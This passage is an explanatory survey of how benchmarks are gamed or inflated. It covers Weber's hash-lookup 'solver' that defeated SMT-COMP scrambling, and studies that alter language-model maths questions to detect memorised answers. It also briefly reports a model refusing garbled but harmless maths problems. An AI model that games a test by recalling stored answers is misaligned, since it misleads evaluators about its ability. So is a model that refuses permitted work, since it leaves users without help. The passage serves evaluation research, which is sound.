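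Randomisation can also remove structure that real problems have. Rotation makes the direction of the axes arbitrary, but in an engineering problem each axis may be a meaningful quantity, such as the thickness of a wall. Ambrosini's own hybrid of CMA-ES and Differential Evolution had the best median result on all seven shifted and rotated functions with 30 variables. On the simulated office building, it came eighth of 11 for energy demand and overheating and ninth for daylight, while methods based on Differential Evolution led. Ambrosini suggests that those methods did well because the building problem has four yes-or-no variables and depends mainly on a few others, which makes it close to separable.

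Researchers also disagree about where optima should be. Brockhoff and colleagues criticise older suites with two or more objectives for placing optimal solutions exactly on the border, which they consider unrealistic. Long and colleagues see the lack of functions with optima near the border as a possible gap in BBOB. In their description of COCO, Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still don't know which regularities are common in real optimisation problems.

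## Can a known problem be rewritten so that a solver cannot recognise it?

The BBOB generator can make new instances on demand. But many suites consist of problems collected from real applications, and nobody has a formula for producing more. Their organisers can instead scramble each problem by renaming and reordering its parts without changing its answer. Competitions between logic solvers have tried this since at least 2003. Organisers can prove that scrambling a logic problem preserves its answer, whereas paraphrasing a question for a language model may accidentally change the answer.

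### Solvers and the SMT Competition

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and decides whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. If so, the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise it is unsatisfiable. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver does the same for formulas that can also contain numbers, arrays or text. Engineers use these solvers to check, for example, that a program meets its specification.

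No known method is fast on every satisfiability formula. In the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that satisfiability is one of tens of thousands of problems that either all have a fast general solution or all lack one. Solvers may still work well on the formulas people care about, but hard ones can take hours, and a table of stored answers would avoid that work.

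The annual SMT Competition has to guard against such tables because it draws its problems from a public library, SMT-LIB. In 2015 it used 154,238 of them, all with known answers. Anyone can contribute problems, including the developers of competing solvers, so the organisers publish every eligible problem in advance to deny contributors a private advantage. They also encourage developers to tune their solvers on these problems. The rules forbid solvers from recognising a problem by its text, and scrambling is meant to make that difficult.

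### Scrambling three lines

The left column below contains three constraints on whole numbers. They are satisfiable, for example with a width of 3 and a height of 2.

| Original | Scrambled | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| width > 0 | x2 + x1 = 5 | 0 < x1 |
| height < width | x1 > x2 | x1 + x2 = 5 |
| width + height = 5 | 0 < x1 | x2 < x1 |

The scrambler the competition used from 2011 removes comments and renames the variables to x1, x2 and so on, in the order they first appear in the original file. It then shuffles the constraints and the terms of each sum, and flips about half of the inequalities, so that "height < width" can become "width > height". A seed determines all the random choices.

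The organisers compute the seed after the deadline for submitting solvers, using rules designed to make it hard for anyone, including themselves, to predict. A developer who knew the seed in advance could scramble the whole public library with it and store the answers to the resulting files, and no scrambler could prevent the solver from looking them up.

### Weber's lookup solver

In 2016, Weber's *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks* showed that a cheater didn't need the seed. Weber, who had helped organise the previous year's competition, wrote a normaliser, a program that puts the constraints and terms the scrambler shuffles into a fixed order and always writes an inequality the same way round. In the example, it turns the original and every scrambled version into the same three lines, shown in the right-hand column of the table.

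The scrambler assigned names predictably, so they were not an obstacle. The normaliser calls the first name in an original file x1 and the second x2, just as the scrambler does, and it leaves the names in a scrambled file unchanged.

Weber normalised all 154,238 problems and computed a hash of each result, a short code identifying the text. The "solver" was the normaliser plus a table that linked each hash to the known answer. Given a scrambled problem, it sorted the text, computed the hash and looked up the answer, without doing any logical reasoning.

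Weber ran it on the competition's computing service and compared it with a "virtual best solver", which takes the best result that any 2015 competitor achieved on each problem.

| | Lookup solver | Virtual best solver |
|---|---|---|
| Problems answered correctly | 154,238 | 153,756 |
| Timeouts (after 2,400 seconds) | 0 | 482 |
| Total time in seconds | 7,729 | 1,721,874 |

The lookup solver, which would have been useless on a new problem, was about 223 times as fast as the virtual best solver and never took longer than 37 seconds on any problem. Timeouts account for about two thirds of the virtual best solver's total time, but even without them, that solver took about 73 times as long as the lookup solver.

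Weber found no reason to believe that anyone had cheated this way. Winners receive little besides recognition from colleagues, and most of the competing solvers, including the best ones, are open source, so others can inspect the code. The experiment shows a weakness in the test, but it is not evidence that the published rankings were wrong.

The normaliser also showed that the library contained many repeated problems. Of 196,375 problems with a single question, 21,084 were exact duplicates of others, and the number rose to 30,799 when Weber counted problems with the same normal form. One problem had 1,499 such versions, so a solver that happened to do well on it could have gained a large undeserved advantage if the competition had used them all. The normaliser also had a legitimate use, because it matched 119 problems with no recorded answer to problems whose answers were known.

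### A better scrambler

Weber set four requirements for a scrambler. It must preserve the answer and be fast enough for files of several gigabytes. Ideally, it should not affect solving times, so it should leave the problem's size and structure much as they were. Finally, without the seed, it should be hard to tell whether one problem is a scrambled version of another. The old scrambler failed only this last requirement.

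Weber fixes this by permuting the names at random. In the example, the scrambler might now swap x1 and x2, so sorting would give "0 < x2" instead of "0 < x1" and the hash would no longer match. With two names, a cheater could try both possibilities, but 20 names can be permuted in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. The extra step made scrambling 28% slower over the whole library, which Weber considered acceptable.

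Weber also proved that recognising a problem after this step is as hard as graph isomorphism, and no harder. Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by lines, are the same except for the names of their points.

A formula can be represented as a graph with one point for each variable and a tree of points for each constraint. Each tree has labels for operators such as + and <, and connects to the variables it uses. Where order matters, as in subtraction, labels also mark the positions. The graph omits the variables' names and the order of the constraints, so two formulas are scrambled versions of each other exactly when their labelled graphs are isomorphic. With a fast test for graph isomorphism, a solver could therefore recognise scrambled formulas quickly.

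In the other direction, we can turn any graph into a formula by creating a true-or-false variable for each point and, for each line, a constraint that the variables at its ends are equal. Two graphs are isomorphic exactly when their formulas are scrambled versions of each other, so a fast way to recognise scrambled formulas would also give a fast test for graph isomorphism.

Nobody has found a graph isomorphism algorithm that runs in polynomial time on all graphs, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the number of points, n. In November 2026, Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz proved in *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* that n^(O(log n)) steps are always enough. The exponent grows with the logarithm of n, whereas in the previous explicit bound it grew with the square of the logarithm.

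### Why the proof does not prevent cheating

The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and a public library may contain few of them. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz note that simple local information, such as how many neighbours each point has, is often enough to identify many of the points. Graphs are difficult when large sets of points still look alike. In the example, only one variable is compared with 0, so a cheater can tell that it is the width even after it is renamed. Weber acknowledged that recognition might be easy for many or all of the existing problems.

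The formulas in the second half of the proof are also trivial to solve. They only require some variables to be equal, so making every variable true satisfies all of them. A cheater would gain nothing by looking up their answers, however hard the formulas are to recognise, so the theorem doesn't show that recognition is difficult for problems where a stored answer would save time.

Two of Weber's requirements also conflict. To keep solving times stable, the scrambler must preserve the problem's structure, but that structure can identify the problem. Scrambling doesn't change the number of variables, the number of constraints or how many times each variable occurs. A cheater doesn't need a unique match if all the matching library problems have the same answer.

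In *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization*, Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues (2024) built a normaliser to make solving times more predictable for ordinary users. Their method also gives an idea of how easy it can be to recognise a rewritten problem. The normaliser first sorts constraints by their pattern, ignoring names, so "height < width" is treated as "first name < second name". If two constraints have the same pattern, it compares where their variables occur in the rest of the problem. It then assigns new names in the sorted order and sorts once more.

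They made ten versions of each problem by shuffling the constraints and permuting the names. In a sample of 4,461 problems, their normaliser reduced all ten versions to the same text for 87%, while Weber's did so for 12%. The sample may have been unusually easy. In the full set of 41,075 problems, their normaliser produced an average of about 3.3 different texts per problem. Since ten is the maximum, at least a quarter of the problems must have had more than one text, compared with 13% in the sample.

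A lookup table built on this normaliser could therefore defeat name permutation on many problems. It would probably succeed less often against the competition's scrambler, which also reorders terms within a constraint, because the normaliser does not handle that reordering. A cheater could still accept near matches. For one family of program-verification problems, all ten versions remained different after normalisation, but on average 98.75% of their lines were identical. Near matching would work only if different problems in the same family had a smaller share of identical lines.

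### The effect on solving time

Scrambling has side effects because solvers are not invariant to it in the way that CMA-ES is invariant to rotation. A typical solver picks a variable, tries a value for it, works out the consequences and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction. When several variables look equally promising, it often takes the one that comes first in the file. A different order can therefore change its choices, and the time to recover from a bad early choice can grow exponentially.

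A project that included Amrollahi and colleagues interviewed users of SMT solvers and collected more than 100 complaints, of which instability was the second most common. For example, an engineer may rename one function in a program and find that a proof that worked the night before no longer finishes.

The 2003 SAT competition shuffled its formulas completely, and the same solver sometimes had totally different running times on the original and shuffled versions. In 2004, solvers did worse on shuffled versions of industrial problems. The competitions later abandoned shuffling, partly because critics argued that it destroyed useful structure and made formulas unnecessarily hard.

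Biere and Heule (2019), in *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, asked whether a gentler method would help. A CNF is the standard input of a SAT solver: a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several variables to have a stated value. They gave the item at position i in a list of n the sorting key

i + w·n·d,

where d is a new random number between 0 and 1 for each item. If w is 0, nothing moves. If w is 0.01, an item can overtake only those within the next 1% of the list, and larger values of w approach a complete shuffle. They applied this to variables and clauses separately or together. They could also flip variables, which swaps the roles of true and false.

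They tested seven leading solvers from the 2017 competition on the original files and 19 scrambled versions of each, using more than 12 years of processor time. The table gives the number of problems solved within 5,000 seconds, averaged over the seven solvers.

| Set of problems | Number of problems | Solved, original files | Solved, scrambled files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 main track | 350 | 180.1 | 178.0 |
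| 2016 application track | 299 | 145.3 | 141.0 |
| 2016 crafted track | 200 | 41.6 | 41.9 |

The average loss was small, and rankings mostly stayed the same. On the 2017 problems, the same solvers came first and last on all 20 versions. But the order could change when scores were close. On the 2016 application problems, CaDiCaL beat MapleLCM by 154 to 152 on the original files, but averaged 145.8 over all 20 versions to MapleLCM's 147.1.

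Some scrambled versions were easier than the originals. Moving clauses within a window of 10% let the solver Glucose 4.1 solve ten more of the 2017 problems. Researchers often present a gain of about ten problems as proof that a new technique works. Biere and Heule therefore recommend running the old solver on several scrambled versions and checking that the new technique beats every run.

### Noise or tuning?

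If the order of a file affected results only through luck, a tester could run several scrambled versions and average the results. Much of the evidence fits this view. On the 2017 problems, MapleLCM lost at least as many solved problems when variables were moved within a window of 1% as when variables and clauses were both completely shuffled and variables were flipped at random. If the damage came mainly from lost structure, the smaller change would probably have done less harm. However, shuffling only the variables, with the same random flipping, did more harm than either.

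Large suites already average out much of the luck. For each of the ten rewritten versions, Amrollahi and colleagues added up each solver's time over all the problems in a category, counting an unsolved problem as twice the 60-second limit. For the solver cvc5 on one category, the totals typically differed from their median by 286 seconds, or 0.3% of the average total of about 102,000 seconds. In most categories of the public library, this percentage was below 2% for both solvers tested. Normalising the input first reduced the 286 seconds to 4 and barely changed the average total. It reduced the variation in every category, though sometimes only slightly.

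The alternative is that solvers perform better on the original files because developers have tuned them on those files. Biere and Heule suggest that this could amount to an unintentional form of lookup. A developer who keeps whichever settings solve the most known problems may end up with settings that happen to produce good early choices for those particular files. Their results offer some support for this explanation. Developers of the 2017 solvers had been able to tune on the 2016 application set for a year, and scrambling that set made the solvers solve about four fewer problems on average. Scrambling the 2017 set made them solve only two fewer, although that set was larger.

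This comparison is weak evidence, though, and Biere and Heule say the difference may be a coincidence. The crafted problems from 2016 had been public for just as long, and scrambling them caused no average loss. The 2017 competition also didn't separate application problems from crafted ones, so the two sets may differ in content. Across both 2016 tracks, scrambling reduced the number of solved problems by about 2%, compared with 1.2% in 2017. Amrollahi and colleagues' results can't settle the question, because they compared rewritten files with normalised ones and left out the originals.

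Solvers may also do better on original files for a legitimate reason. The order of variables often reflects the problem's structure. For example, a program that translates a circuit into a formula may number neighbouring parts consecutively. Real users' files have such an order too, so a solver that benefits from it is not exploiting a quirk of the suite. Complete shuffling would then underestimate how well the solver works in practice. A better test of tuning would apply the same shuffling to old public problems and to new ones from the same sources, and check whether the solver's performance drops more on the old ones.

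### What the competitions do now

The SMT Competition (SMT-COMP) still uses an official scrambler, with a seed, in all its tracks. Weber expected the organisers to adopt the improved version in 2016. Amrollahi and colleagues describe the predictable naming as a weakness of the scrambler in use "at the time", which suggests that the organisers did adopt it.

Meanwhile, looking up answers has become easier. Schurr, Bobot and colleagues, who maintain the library, report in *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library* that its 2025 release has 495,180 problems. They have also published a database of the surviving results of past competitions, including each solver's answer to each problem. It should save researchers much repeated work, but a cheater could also use it as an answer table. The cheater would still have to match each scrambled problem to its entry. Even for their own purposes, Schurr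 and colleagues found it challenging to design an identifier that survives common edits to a file.

The SAT competitions have relied more on making solvers justify their answers. By 2017, solvers in the main track had to supply a solution for any formula they declared satisfiable and a proof for any they declared unsatisfiable. Biere and Heule consider these requirements a strong barrier to looking up stored answers. The barrier is higher for unsatisfiable formulas because a proof can be enormous, while a solution needs only one bit per variable. Biere and Heule also expected the competitions to gain more from selecting problems carefully than from scrambling them.

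Neither scrambling problems nor requiring proofs can clearly distinguish a solver that recognises a specific problem from one that recognises its type. Some solvers choose a strategy by counting how often each kind of operation occurs in a formula, which also helps on new problems. Scrambling barely changes these counts. If a developer defines categories of counts so narrowly that each contains a single library problem, the solver can store the best strategy for every known problem and still produce valid proofs.

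## How do language models do when known questions are altered?

A language model can memorize the answer to a benchmark question or a method that solves questions of that type. Researchers test for both by altering known questions and comparing scores. In 2024, many models lost accuracy when only the names and numbers in school problems changed. The leading models of 2026 handle most changes of that kind, but some edits still lower their scores by several points, and a few lower them by much more.

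### Three kinds of alteration

Altering a question can leave the answer unchanged, change the answer but not the method, or change the method or direction of the reasoning. The table shows each kind of alteration applied to the same school problem.

| What changes | Question | Answer | What still works from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ana buys 4 pens at £3 each. What does she pay? | £12 | The answer or the method |
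| Wording only | Ben gets four rulers. Each costs £3. How much does he spend? | £12 | The answer or the method |
| Numbers | Ana buys 7 pens at £2 each. What does she pay? | £14 | The method |
| Method | Ana buys 4 pens at £3 each, but every third pen is free. What does she pay? | £9 | Neither |
| Direction | Ana pays £12 for pens at £3 each. How many does she buy? | 4 | Neither |

A model that has memorised the answer "£12" can still pass when the question is reworded, if it recognises the question, but it fails when the numbers change. A model that multiplies the two numbers in every shopping question can handle new numbers, but it wrongly answers £12 when every third pen is free. Rewording mainly exposes models that depend on the exact text, such as the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained to recite the MATH test set.

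Changing the numbers in a question can also make it nonsensical, with an answer such as two and a half buses, so test builders need a way to check the questions they generate.

### How a template is made and checked

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates. For each question, annotators marked the variables, listed the values each could take, and wrote the conditions that keep the question and its answer correct.

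Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, reprint one of these templates. Someone peels p shrimps a minute and sautés them in batches of b, with each batch taking t minutes. How long does it take to peel and sauté n shrimps? The answer is

n/p + (n/b)·t.

The name and the food come from lists. The value of p ranges from 4 to 15, b from 20 to 50 in steps of 5, t from 5 to 20, and n from 60 to 200 in steps of 10. Both p and b must divide n, which rules out fractions of a minute and partly filled pans. With p = 6, b = 30, t = 10 and n = 90, the answer is 15 + 30 = 45 minutes. With n = 100, peeling would take 16⅔ minutes, so the generator rejects that combination. Only 2,096 of the 20,160 combinations satisfy both conditions. Because conditions like these exclude so many values, Mirzadeh and colleagues had to widen the number ranges slightly from those in the original questions.

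Mirzadeh and colleagues then checked automatically that none of the original values remained in the template's text, that the original values satisfied the conditions, and that putting them back reproduced the original answer. People also reviewed ten random instances of each template. After testing the models, the researchers went back to any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. These checks are good at catching wrong answers but might not catch a variant that is a little harder than its original.

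The finished benchmark has 50 instances of each template, or 5,000 questions, arranged as 50 versions of the same 100-question test. The extra instances add less precision than their number suggests. Suppose a test has k templates with n instances each, and let q be a model's chance of solving a random instance of a given template. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* uses a formula under which the variance of the model's average score is

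(σ² + E[q(1 − q)]/n) / k,

where σ² is the variance of q between templates and E denotes the average over templates. More instances shrink only the second term. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which has 100 templates with 20 instances each, going from 10 instances to 20 reduced the standard error by just 3%. Those 2,000 questions measured accuracy about as precisely as 213 separate original questions would have.

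### What GSM-Symbolic found in 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier, giving each one eight solved examples before the question. For 21 of them, the score on the original 100 questions was above the centre of the 50 variant scores. The table gives four examples. "Two extra clauses" means a longer problem with more to work out, while an irrelevant clause leaves the answer unchanged.

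| Accuracy (%) | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Average scores fell more when the numbers in a question were changed than when the names were. When only the names changed, the original score was close to the middle of the variant scores. Changing the numbers also made scores vary more from one version of the test to another, and changing both had the largest effect. Many of the drops were small, however, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports a statistically significant effect for only 8 of 20 re-evaluated models.

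The irrelevant clauses had a far larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell the most, by more than 65 percentage points. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause generally didn't restore its accuracy, though it helped some weaker models considerably.

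Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning formally. That is hard to accept as a general claim because, in their own table, o1-preview did almost as well with two extra clauses as on the original questions. Some of the irrelevant clauses might also mislead people. One question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and "if" normally introduces something that matters. Testing people on the same questions would help separate weak reasoning from misleading wording.

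### Newly written lookalikes

A template stays close to one original question. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, instead had people write a new test in the style of GSM8K, much as Recht and colleagues had rebuilt ImageNet. The 1,205 questions in the new test, GSM1k, were written without help from language models.

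Zhang and colleagues tried to make their new test as difficult as GSM8K. They asked for the same mix of solution lengths and discarded questions until the sizes of the answers matched. A second group of annotators solved each question independently, and the team dropped any question on which the answers differed. Other annotators picked out the one new question among four old ones 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new questions or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was probably no harder.

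Models scored up to about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and nearly every version of Phi and Mistral did worse on the new questions. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new questions, so its GSM8K score was too high but did not come only from memorization.

Memorised test questions seem to explain only part of these drops. Models that assigned the GSM8K questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops, a version of Mistral trained with feedback on its solution steps, assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data, showed hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar questions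 or chosen their final model by its GSM8K score.

### Functional MATH

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) applied templates to harder problems, from the MATH suite. It rewrote 2,060 of the suite's 5,000 test problems as short programs that choose new values, print the question and calculate the answer. In one original problem, the letters of SIXTEEN are shuffled, and the probability that the two Es are not next to each other is 5/7. The program generates another word with two adjacent Es, and the answer for a word of n letters is (n − 2)/n. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

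Srivastava and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the model got the original and all three new versions right. Their main result was a "reasoning gap" of 58% to 80%, which is the drop from the original score as a percentage of that score. The strict scoring and relative measure make the gap sound much worse than anything in GSM-Symbolic. GPT-4 solved 1,299 originals (25.98% of the suite) and 541 problems in all four versions (10.82%), a gap of 58%. For 239 of those 541, no variation was possible, so the three other versions were identical to the original.

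This rule produces a large gap even without memorisation. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each version of a problem, old or new, and its errors are independent. It scores 80% on the originals but solves all four versions only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, so its reasoning gap is 49%. The rule is a reasonable way to identify which problems a model can solve reliably, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much the model has memorised.

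Some variants were also harder than their originals, or faulty. One problem asks for the chance that two spinners with single-digit labels give a two-digit even product. In the published code, the new labels can have five digits, and the first spinner can have more labels than the four sections described in the text. GPT-4 answered that each of the three new versions had no solution. Srivastava and colleagues took this as a sign that its original success was spurious, but difficult arithmetic or a contradictory question could have led to the same answers. They acknowledge that very large numbers occasionally occur, and that better prompts, such as asking for step-by-step work, would probably reduce the gap.

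### Edits that defeat the known method

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared simple edits, which leave a problem's original solution method usable, with hard edits, which rule it out, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or removing a symmetry. Twelve PhD students took problems from the hardest level of MATH and made a simple and a hard version of each, changing the text as little as possible. Both edits change the answer. After a second annotator checked every problem, 279 pairs remained.

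| Accuracy (%) | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Simple edits had little effect on the strongest models, but all 18 models did worse on the hard edits. Huang and colleagues see the first result as progress since Functional MATH. They may be right, but they also scored each version separately instead of requiring four correct answers in a row.

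MetaMath 13B seems to have memorised particular problems. Some of the original problems came from MATH's practice problems, which developers commonly train on, and others came from its test set. After a simple edit, MetaMath's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the practice problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems.

The drops on hard edits are more difficult to interpret, because Huang and colleagues deliberately made those problems harder. They read a sample of errors to find out how often models were misapplying a familiar method. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten at a round table, and the probability that they are sitting in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first must be sitting next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then be in the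 middle, so the probability is a third as large, 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12.

Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors by hand and estimated that memorised methods caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These samples are small, and deciding why a model made a mistake takes judgement, but the estimates suggest that more than half of each model's errors had other causes.

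### Same question, stranger text

By 2026, leading models could solve nearly all of the older school and competition problems, so researchers looked for alterations that still caused errors. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) keeps every number and answer in the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions but disguises the text in 13 ways. Some versions replace words with defined code names or reverse the letters in each word. Others mix in a second problem, word by word or letter by letter, or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. In nearly every case, the prompt explains how to undo the change.

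GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Models with downloadable weights lost much more, 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Changing only the direction of the text could make a large difference. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% and Qwen3 16% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% and about 1% when it ran up and down the columns.

Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the garbled text as an attempt to bypass its restrictions. A model can therefore do badly on a variant for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Decoding also accounts for part of the weaker models' losses, because they had to reconstruct the question before solving it, and any response that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong. Few real questions are garbled like this,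 and a model that decodes one can still use a remembered answer.

### Reversed questions

*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the change of direction in the last row of the pen example. Its program hides one number in a problem, adds the original answer as a known fact, and has a language model rewrite the result as a natural question whose correct answer is the hidden number. A language model then tries to solve the new question, and the program keeps it only if the model gets the hidden number and finds no ambiguity or clue that gives away the answer.

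Reversing questions often lowered scores on some benchmarks and raised them on others. Of 20 open models, 15 did worse on reversed GSM8K questions, but 14 did better on reversed AIME 2025 problems. DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on AIME 2024 but rose from 69.0% to 74.2% on MATH-500. Gemma3-27B rose from 16.4% to 43.6% on AIME 2025. One possible reason for such gains is that the hidden number is often small, which makes it easier to guess or find by trial. The filter may also remove the hardest reversals, because it keeps only those that a model has solved.

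A model can get a similar average score on original and altered questions while answering different ones correctly. Many models solved some MATH-500 problems only in the original direction and others only in reverse. Reversal also caused many failures on GSM8K questions that models had still solved after the numbers were changed, so doing well on templates does not guarantee flexible reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the original answer to the reversed question. This happened in 2.9% of responses on MATH-500, which dates from 2021, but only 0.4% on AIME 2025. They consider this suggestive but not conclusive evidence of memorisation. A simpler explanation for some of these cases is that the reversed question contains the original answer, which a model could copy by mistake.

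### Searching for the hardest instances

GSM-Symbolic draws its instances at random, so it estimates how a model does on a typical one. Mondorf and colleagues looked for the instances of a template on which a model does worst. Their method first collects 200 of the model's correct responses to the template and records the average internal activity during each. It treats an instance as more difficult the further the model's activity on it is from the activity recorded for those responses. The search starts from one instance, changes one name or number at a time, and keeps the 16 most difficult versions found so far, repeating this for 15 rounds.

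After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's typical accuracy on the retained versions was 0%. Averaged over all the instances the search scored, Llama 3.2 3B did 17.6% worse than on the original questions, compared with 9.7% worse on random instances. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama 3.1 70B was the most robust, losing only 2.3% under the search. These models all date from 2024, so the results don't show how easily the search would find failures in current models.

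Mondorf and colleagues suggest that superficial cues and contamination may explain such drops. But a search that selects for failure will lower the score of any model that sometimes makes mistakes, whether or not it has seen the originals. In their examples, the moderately difficult instances typically led to small arithmetic errors. The method is more useful for finding where a model is unreliable than for estimating how much its original score was inflated.

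### Alterations that still lower scores

The next table gives results for newer models from four 2026 papers. *Correction or Manipulation?* reorders the answer options of 360 multiple-choice questions. *MemoReason* replaces the real people and things in a question with fictitious ones, so that a model cannot rely on what it knows about the real ones. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* covers 13 kinds of disturbance in science tasks that take several turns of conversation. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* has models work out what 684 known programs do, each with its original input and ten new ones.

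| Alteration | Model | Original accuracy (%) | Altered accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered answer options | GPT-6 Luna | 77.5 | 79.2 |
| Reordered answer options | GPT-6 Luna Pro | 81.7 | 79.4 |
| Fictitious names | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 |
| Fictitious names | GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7 | 90.3 |
| Disturbed science tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.7 | 88.1 |
| Disturbed science tasks | Average of eight models | 88.7 | 83.2 |
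| New program inputs | GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 |

The changes for the two GPT-6 models are small enough to be due to chance. For each model, about 28 of the 360 questions switched between right and wrong, but the switches in each direction largely cancelled out. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. Because its accuracy was already high, this drop of 3.4 points meant almost 1.8 times as many mistakes.

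GPT-5.2's score fell by almost 20 points when only the inputs changed, the largest drop in the table. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the new inputs than on the old ones. So strong models can respond very differently to the same alteration, and one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

Typing errors can also still reduce accuracy. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard mistakes lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 points in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. This was the largest average drop among the leading systems tested. On clean text, GPT-5.4 was about as accurate with that mode as without it. Accuracy fell most on school arithmetic, perhaps because a misspelled word there can hide a quantity or an operation.

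Irrelevant information remains a problem in at least some settings. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam and found that adding a red herring lowered their accuracy, yet they rated the altered questions as easier. A user who relied on those ratings would therefore have been less cautious about questions the models were more likely to get wrong.

An edit can also leave a question with no valid answer, as when Ana buys 4 pens and gives 6 of them away. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes 4,473 altered questions at five levels of severity, the highest of which includes impossible premises. The four models tested, all older ones including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed fairly accurate through the first four levels but failed almost completely on the impossible questions. Across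 all questions at the highest level, o4-mini scored 65%, down from 98% on the unaltered questions.

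## When does a lower score on a variant show that the original score was inflated?

A model that has memorised benchmark questions should score lower on altered versions of them. Inferring memorisation from a lower score is much less reliable, because several other things can also produce a positive variant gap, which is the score on original items minus the score on their transformed variants.

| Explanation | Example | Possible check |
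|---|---|---|
| Memorised originals | The model recalls a published answer | Compare with a model that never saw the originals |
| Harder variants | The new numbers have more digits | Measure difficulty and adjust for it |
| Faulty variants | An "irrelevant" clause could change the answer | Review the variants, or have people solve them |
| Sensitivity to format | The model copes badly with one style of prompt | Repeat the test with other prompts |
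| Selection of items | Researchers alter only the questions the model solved | Run the originals again |
| Chance | The model was lucky on the originals | Calculate the standard error |

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study that made 50 new versions of each of 100 school maths problems, is the best case for examining these explanations. Several researchers have reanalysed or repeated it, and its authors have replied to one of the critiques.

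### How large a gap can chance produce?

In the study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, Phi-3-mini solved 85 of the 100 original questions and averaged 80.7% on the variants. A score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 3.6 points, so another 100 questions of the same kind could easily have given 80% or 90%. Using 5,000 variants makes the variant score much more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the original score, so the 4.3-point gap is only about 1.2 standard errors.

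Mirzadeh and colleagues got a very different result because they treated 85% as exact and tested whether the average of their 50 variant scores differed from it. Those scores had a standard deviation of 2.94 points, so their average had a standard error of about 0.4 points, which makes the same gap ten standard errors wide.

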